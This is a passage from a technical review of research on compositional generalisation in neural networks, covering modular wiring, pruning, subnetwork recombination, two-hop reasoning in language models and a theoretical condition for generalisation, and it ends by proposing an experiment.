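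The number of training examples needed for modules to emerge grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show what happens when that input changes, and each added input multiplies the number needed. A learner told in advance how the task divides could learn a separate function of each input, and would need only about as many examples as for one function. The penalty therefore produces modules most easily when the training data already cover most combinations of inputs and leave little to generalise to.

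For their test on new combinations, Qian and colleagues therefore used a hand-built modular network, with weight decay and no special penalty. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \exp\!\big(-2(x_1^2+x_2^2)\big)$$

The training points lay inside the unit circle where $x_1x_2 > 0$, so the two inputs always had the same sign. The test points had inputs with opposite signs ($x_1x_2 < 0$). Each input had taken both positive and negative values in training, so the test points were new combinations of familiar values.

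In the modular network, each input had its own block of units, and later layers combined the blocks' outputs. Its error was almost the same on the new quadrants as on the familiar ones. A fully connected network of the same size did much worse on the new quadrants. So did a bottleneck network, which was the same as the modular one except that both inputs fed into its first hidden layer. The narrow connection between the early and late layers therefore does not explain why the modular network generalised. Its two blocks had learned the functions $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, apart from a scale factor and a constant. The results were similar for randomly generated functions with held-out regions scattered over the input space.

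Even so, two or three of 20 modular networks learned a wrong solution that fitted the training data perfectly. In its simplest form, each block squares its input but keeps the input's sign, and the later layers ignore the sign of the total. The squares add up correctly when both inputs have the same sign, but cancel when the signs differ. At (0.5, −0.5), for example, the function should be about 0.37, but this solution gives 1. The computation is still separated and reused, because each block handles a single input in the same way every time, even though what the blocks compute is wrong. Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when averaging over the 20 networks, which removed these failures from the average.

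This is the clearest evidence so far that modular wiring can cause generalisation, because the networks trained on the same data and differed mainly in their connections. But the designers knew the target was built from separate functions of each input, and matched the wiring to it. The experiment doesn't show whether a network that became modular through the penalty would generalise as well, or whether a division that doesn't match the task would help at all.

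### Recombining subnetworks by hand

If routing is the main obstacle to reuse, researchers can do the routing themselves and check whether the learned parts work in new arrangements. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, October 2026) did this with a network that had three hidden layers of 300 units and received two strings of seven binary digits, $a$ and $b$. The network learned five calculations together, with separate outputs for each: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. An L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights, pushed unneeded weights towards zero.

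To find the subnetwork for a calculation, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn, measured how much the corresponding output changed, and kept the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects. They didn't train a mask to do the task, so they were less likely to create an ability the network hadn't learned. Across 30 runs, each subnetwork kept much of the accuracy on its own calculation and lost accuracy on the others.

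The penalty made the weights more specialised, mainly in the deepest hidden layer. The median specialisation in that layer was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one, on a scale where 0 means the important weights matter equally to all five calculations and 1 means each matters to only one. Weights in earlier layers remained more widely shared.

Shi and colleagues then computed $a(a+b)$ by combining the subnetworks for simpler calculations, without retraining. In one arrangement, the addition subnetwork calculated $a+b$, and the multiplication subnetwork multiplied the result by $a$. In the other, separate subnetworks calculated $a^2$ and $ab$, and the addition subnetwork added them. Between steps, the researchers rounded the outputs to binary digits and fed them back in through the original input units. With a strong penalty, both arrangements did at least as well as the full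 network on $a(a+b)$.

This shows that the parts are reusable, at least when someone else connects them, but not that the network reuses them itself. The rounding and re-entry solved the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues identified, because every subnetwork received its input in the form it had received in training. The original network had also learned $a(a+b)$ as one of its five tasks, so this was not a held-out combination. A stronger test would leave the composite calculation out of training and check whether the network can connect the parts itself.

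The role of the penalty is also uncertain. It made the subnetworks smaller and less diffuse, but recombination worked to some extent in networks trained without it, so the experiment doesn't establish that the penalty made the subnetworks reusable. The accuracy scores count individual binary digits, so a subnetwork can get a fair proportion right without doing the calculation.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they specified in advance the calculations, the outputs and the way to combine them. It is an open question whether such subnetworks can be found when nobody has divided up the task.

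### Pruning and depth

Pruning, which removes units or connections after training, is another way to encourage structure. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) applied it to networks that each draw a single image by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. The target images came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The networks evolved on the site are sparse, and their units often correspond to recognisable parts or symmetries. Ordinary training can reproduce the same pictures with far more tangled networks.

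Do and colleagues compared the activations of units in the same layer. When two units were too similar, they removed one at random, then retrained the rest. They repeated this several times, and one network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343. Its remaining units showed clearer shapes and more consistent symmetry.

Each nonzero weight in a network was changed in turn, and a vision-language model judged whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The network's score is the fraction of weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three test pictures, while the similarity method always scored above 0 with the same number of weights. The difference must therefore come from which weights remained and their learned values.

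The score also depended on depth. The researchers varied depth by up to three layers in each direction, and each picture's score peaked at one depth and was lower on both sides. They tried to predict the best depth from how well the image file compressed. Their predictions were usually within six layers of it, a wider margin than the range of depths they had tested, so they are a rough guide at best.

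They also offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that compositional solutions make up a tiny share of all solutions unless the network has the ideal width and depth, in which case the share approaches 1. Their own upper bound contradicts the claim about the ideal size. For a target with seven basic parts of two inputs each, the ideal network has three layers of 14 units, and the bound on the share of compositional solutions is less than two in a billion.

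The score doesn't measure separation or reuse. A weight with no visible effect on the picture passes the test, and nobody disables one part of the network to see whether the others still work. More importantly for generalisation, each network draws only one picture, and the main experiments don't hold out any combination of parts. Do and colleagues conclude that generalisation requires architectural constraints of this kind, but their evidence concerns how well a picture withstands small changes to the weights. A more relevant test would train one network to draw several objects in different colours, then ask it to draw one of them in a colour that object never had in training.

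## What happens when both are examined in one network?

Most of the experiments so far fixed or measured only one of the two properties. Questions that can be answered in two steps let researchers examine both in the same language model. To give the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, a model can first identify Martin Scorsese and then recall 1942, or it can go straight from the film to the year. Both routes give the same answer, but only the first divides the computation into steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for these steps inside several models and compared them with how the models represent the questions and answers.

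### Two routes to one answer

All 18 tasks have the form $g(f(x))$. For example, $f$ might turn a word into its antonym and $g$ might translate the result into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". Other tasks use arithmetic, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt contained ten solved examples and usually didn't name the functions.

Models often fail at such tasks even when they can do each step separately. The compositionality gap, which Ofir Press and colleagues described in 2022, is how often a model gets the combined question wrong when it gets each step right. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from 74% to 49% as OLMo 2 models grew from 1 billion to 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, and the gap was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter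 Llama model than in the 70-billion one. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps than models that don't. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined questions that Llama 3 (3B) answered correctly. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations at an intermediate layer. That step scores every word or piece of a word as a possible output. If "authentic" ranks near the top in a middle layer and "auténtico" takes over later, the model has probably worked out the antonym as an intermediate step. Their measure is one divided by the intermediate answer's highest rank across layers.

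The antonym appeared clearly in the Spanish task, but the director didn't appear at all in the film task. Two tasks with the same arithmetic structure could also differ, depending on whether they added 10 or 100. The measure was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of the examples, so the model mostly used one route or the other.

To explain the choice of route, the researchers tested whether each task was a translation in embedding space, meaning that one fixed shift leads from every question to its answer:

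$$e(x) + t \approx u\big(g(f(x))\big)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the average of the model's vectors for the input's tokens, $u$ is the vector it uses to score the first token of the answer, and $t$ is a single vector shared by all examples of a task. $t$ was fitted on 100 examples and checked on the rest. Across tasks, the trace of an intermediate answer was weaker when the translation fitted better, with an $r^2$ of 0.65, and between 0.61 and 0.75 in four other models.

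So simple geometry was associated with less step-by-step computation. The shift represents the whole function $g(f(x))$ rather than $f$ or $g$, so this geometry differs from the additive structure in the earlier sections. The fit could also be good only because a task has a narrow range of answers. For example, most directors' birth years begin with the same few digits, and the test uses only the first token.

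Accuracy was only weakly related to either property, with an $r^2$ of 0.22 for the trace of an intermediate answer and 0.10 for the geometry. Only 12 tasks had enough correct answers to include, so an $r^2$ of 0.22 is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one. In OLMo 2 (13B), accuracy was more closely related to the trace, with an $r^2$ of 0.45.

### Familiar facts and hidden steps

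These correlations concern accuracy on facts that were probably in the models' training data. Nobody removed particular combinations of facts from that data, so it may have given the year of a director's birth alongside the film's title. For a well-known film, memorising this link works as well as computing the answer in two steps, but it can't help with a film whose director the model has only just learned. The weak correlation with accuracy therefore doesn't show that step-by-step computation is unimportant for new combinations. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect it to help with these, but they didn't test this.

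The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer, because it detects only information in the directions the model uses to score output words. A model could hold "Scorsese" in other directions until a later layer uses it. When the researchers used another decoding method, which inserts the activations into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, the $r^2$ between geometry and route fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

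The model does not necessarily use an intermediate answer that is visible. To check this, they took the activations for one word in an antonym-translation task and inserted them while the model was processing another word in a task with a different target language. The score of the original correct answer fell by 0.95 on average, but the score of the answer that combined the new word with the original target language rose by only 0.20. Replacing the activations therefore disrupted the old answer far more than it produced the new one. Intermediate answers also appeared in many questions that the model got wrong.

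### A circuit that can be traced

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, avoided the uncertainty about familiar facts by training small transformers from scratch on invented ones. They used 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, in the form "Barack's wife is Michelle". They trained the networks on every fact individually, and on two-hop questions, such as "When was Barack's wife born?", built from only 95% of the facts. They then tested the networks on unseen two-hop questions built from the same 95%, and on questions built from the other 5%, which we'll call single-only facts.

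A network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then, its accuracy on the unseen questions about the 95% had reached at most 9.2%, but it rose to nearly 100% with about 50 times as much training. Generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on questions built from single-only facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation with the logit lens and interventions. They changed one item in the question, recorded the resulting activation, and inserted it into the original run to see whether the answer changed. In the eight-layer network, the layers up to the fifth looked up the first fact and represented the linking entity, Michelle. The layers above combined Michelle with the second relation and looked up her birth year. The network therefore had to store any fact used in both hops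 twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones.

This circuit still needs less storage than memorising every question. With 7.2 training questions for each of the 38,000 facts in the 95%, memorisation means storing 273,600 answers on top of the 40,000 facts, whereas two copies of every fact come to 80,000 items. Wang and colleagues argue that training slowly favours the smaller solution, helped by weight decay. But nothing in training pushes the network to store single-only facts in the upper layers, because no training question uses them as a second hop. On the questions it fails, the network still represents the linking entity correctly, but its upper layers lack the fact needed for the second hop.

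The linking entity was also readable at layer 5 before grokking, when it had very little effect on the answer. Someone using only the logit lens could have concluded that the network was reasoning in two steps when it was mostly memorising.

The same kind of network succeeded on single-only facts when it had to compare two entities, for instance by age. The lower layers looked up both ages in parallel, each at its own entity's position in the input, and the upper layers compared them. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so one copy of each fact was enough. The comparison network therefore reused its lookup, while the composition network learned it separately for each hop. When Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their weights with the last four, composition also began to work for single-only facts, though much more slowly than for the others.

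### What later studies found

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the composition experiment and added questions in which only one of the two facts was single-only. The standard network eventually learned to answer these questions when the single-only fact was the first of the two, but stayed near chance when it was the second, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts.

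They tried two remedies. In one, they trained only the upper layers further, feeding them single-only facts as pairs of activations instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on the failed questions. Because the training didn't touch the lower layers and included no two-hop questions, this experiment comes closest of any here to changing the computation without changing the earlier representation. It also shows that the network didn't have to share one lookup between the hops, as long as both copies contained the facts they needed.

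The other remedy was weight sharing, which Wang and colleagues had tried. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two kinds of transformer with shared weights, on invented facts and on natural-language questions built from a real knowledge base.

| Network and data | No single-only fact | First fact single-only | Second fact single-only | Both single-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
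| Llama-style, invented | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, real | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, real | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Sharing weights changed the representations as well. In the standard network, the linking entity's activations at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 to those its name produced at layer 1. With shared weights, the similarity was 0.81. Like the shared adder in the previous section, a shared lookup needs its input in the same form both times, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from reusing the weights and how much from the common form.

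Other studies mostly support the account. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found that networks could use a fact learned from one-hop questions in a two-hop question only if the fact had appeared in the same position of such questions in training. This held for both positions, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that facts seen only in one-hop questions eventually worked as the first hop. That ability emerged late in training, so the difference may come from how long the networks trained. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) obtained late generalisation on real-world facts by augmenting the data, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the ratio of two-hop questions to facts determines how fast a network generalises. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied transformers with shared weights, concluded that grokking and the generalising circuit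 can occur without each other.

A model that writes down its intermediate answer can read that answer back as an ordinary word and use the same weights again for the next step. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) found this kind of reuse in a two-layer transformer. Networks trained to write out two steps couldn't go directly to three, but they succeeded when the researchers split the problem into a pair of two-step problems.

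Where a network stores its facts can't be the only obstacle. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts for a simple two-hop question in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall anything. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, none reliably beat guessing.

### A necessary and sufficient condition

In these experiments, generalisation depended on both the layout of the computation and the form of the intermediate result. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a condition that combines the two. It describes a network as a graph of components, each of which turns input values into an output value, and compares this graph with a reference graph. The reference graph divides up the task in a way that always gives the right answer, and every component's test inputs also occurred in training.

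The network must meet three requirements. First, its graph must have the same structure as some reference graph, with corresponding components in corresponding places. The other two concern the intermediate values. For a component $c$, let $\xi_c$ be the set of all pairs $(v(h), v(z))$ that occur in training, where $v(h)$ is the network's value and $v(z)$ is the reference value at the same place. The representation must be unambiguous, so that no value of $h$ goes with two values of $z$. It must also be minimised, so that the network uses no more values than the task needs:

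$$|\text{domain}(\xi_c)| = |\text{image}(\xi_c)|$$

Together, these two requirements make the network's values match the reference values one to one.

The proof that this is sufficient works upwards from the inputs. In the test, each component of the reference graph receives inputs that it also received in some training example. Because the values match one to one, the corresponding component of the network has also received its inputs before, so it produces the same output as it did then. The same holds for the next component, and so on up to the answer, which was correct in training.

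The proof that the condition is necessary is much weaker. Li assumes that a network can provably generalise only if every component has already received its test inputs during training. A network that gives all the right answers then serves as its own reference graph and meets the three requirements trivially. So the theorem shows only that a network which breaks the condition has no guarantee of success, not that it will fail. As Li points out, such a network could still succeed if it happened to start with the right weights.

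The theorem applies to the colour-and-shape example only if colour and shape are separate inputs. If the blue square is a single image, the first component to process it receives an input that was not in its training data. With separate inputs, the factor-unit network from the section on measuring modularity meets the condition, because its colour unit received blue in training and its shape unit received squares. Each unit must take different values for its two inputs to get the training answers right, so the one-to-one match follows. The combination-unit network does not meet the condition, because each of its hidden units receives colour and shape together, and the blue square is a new pair. It still names the blue square correctly, but only because we chose its weights by hand.

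The condition on representations matters when the input contains irrelevant detail. Suppose the colours come in three shades, navy, sky blue and crimson, and the network must give names such as "blue square". One component encodes the shade as a value, and a second combines that value with the shape to produce the name. Training includes every combination except the navy square. If the first component gives navy and sky blue the same value, the second receives the same input for a navy square as for a sky-blue one, so it names the navy square correctly. If the first component gives each shade a different value, the second has never received the navy value with a square and could give any answer. If the first component gave navy and crimson the same value, the network would get some training answers wrong.

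The theorem requires both a matching structure and representations that take a limited number of values, but it doesn't restrict how those values are arranged in activation space. In the factor-unit network, additive structure results from how the units are connected.

Li also tested the condition by training a network to compute $(x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus x_3$ on binary inputs, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network trained on six of the eight possible inputs. With the right structure, suitable training data and a penalty that compressed the intermediate value, it got both held-out inputs right in all 25 runs. Removing any one of the three reduced accuracy to zero, so the right structure was not enough without compression. Zero is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that this task pushes networks toward wrong answers, and the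 effect may be smaller on other tasks.

### An experiment that varies both

An ordinary network failed in Liang and colleagues' bump task, while Qian and colleagues' modular network succeeded on new quadrants. Both experiments gave networks separate coordinates and used a Gaussian function, but they differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the different outcomes to the architectures alone. The bump network had to draw a whole image of a bump that could move, while the modular network had to output one number from a function that never changed. The held-out regions also differed, because in the modular task the function takes the same values in the held-out region as in the training region. Qian and colleagues' own comparison with a fully connected network is better controlled, but every network in it received separate inputs, so it doesn't show what modular wiring would do with a mixed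 representation.

A better experiment would vary the representation and the wiring separately on the same task. The stimuli could combine ten colours, five warm and five cool, with ten shapes, five rounded and five angular. The network would have to answer yes if a figure is warm and rounded or cool and angular, and no otherwise. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem shows that no additive readout can do this, so the network would have to combine colour and shape nonadditively. It would train on half of the 100 combinations, with every colour appearing with both kinds of shape and every shape with both kinds of colour.

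The researcher would set the representation by hand and freeze it. Let $a_{ij}$ be the factor code for colour $i$ and shape $j$, with ten units for the colours and ten for the shapes. Let $b_{ij}$ be a random pattern over the same 20 units, drawn separately for each combination. After subtracting the mean from both and giving them equal variance, the network's input is

$$r_{ij} = \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; a_{ij} + \sqrt{\lambda}\; b_{ij}$$

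The number $\lambda$ controls how conjunctive the code is. From the baseline derived earlier, the additive fit should be about $1 - 9\lambda/11$, which is 1 for $\lambda = 0$ and 0.59 for $\lambda = 0.5$. Using $\lambda = 1$ would be pointless because no network could do better than chance with a purely conjunctive code.

For the wiring, one network would send the ten colour units to one block and the ten shape units to another. Each block would output one number, and later layers would combine the two. The other network would send all 20 units to a single block that outputs two numbers, with the same later layers and the same total number of weights. Both networks would then have the same narrow connection, two numbers passed to the later layers, and would differ only in whether the units are divided between blocks.

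Let $A_{11}$ be the accuracy on held-out combinations with the additive code and divided wiring, $A_{10}$ with the additive code and shared wiring, $A_{01}$ with the mixed code and divided wiring, and $A_{00}$ with the mixed code and shared wiring. The interaction is

$$I = (A_{11} - A_{10}) - (A_{01} - A_{00})$$

If $I$ is near zero, dividing the wiring helps about equally with either code. If the network needs both properties, accuracy might be 90% when it has both and 50% in the other three cases, so $I$ would be 40 points. Each property would appear to add 20 points on average, although neither helps without the other.

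The researcher should also check that the divided network divides the work. Replacing the colour block's output with its output for another figure of the same colour should leave the answer unchanged, much as Zhang and colleagues swapped representations of the same entity. The analysis should include all runs, even those in which a modular network learns a wrong solution. Because the wiring shapes every later layer, the experiment would measure the effect of the input code, not of representations throughout the network.

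Another condition would rotate the additive code, so that each block of the divided network receives a mixture of colour and shape while the additive fit stays at 1. If accuracy falls, the code and the wiring have to match, not just score well separately.

This design tests separation, but the two-hop experiments suggest that reuse matters too. A researcher could test reuse by putting two figures in each input, one on the left and one on the right, and showing blue only on the left during training. The network could process the two sides with the same weights or with separate ones, and the figures could arrive in the same code on both sides or in different codes. Zhang and colleagues changed both the weights and the codes at once when they shared weights between layers. A network with separate weights should fail on a blue figure on the right, and so should one with shared weights but unrelated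 codes. It is still an open question how similar the two codes must be before shared weights help. The researcher could measure this by gradually changing one code into the other.
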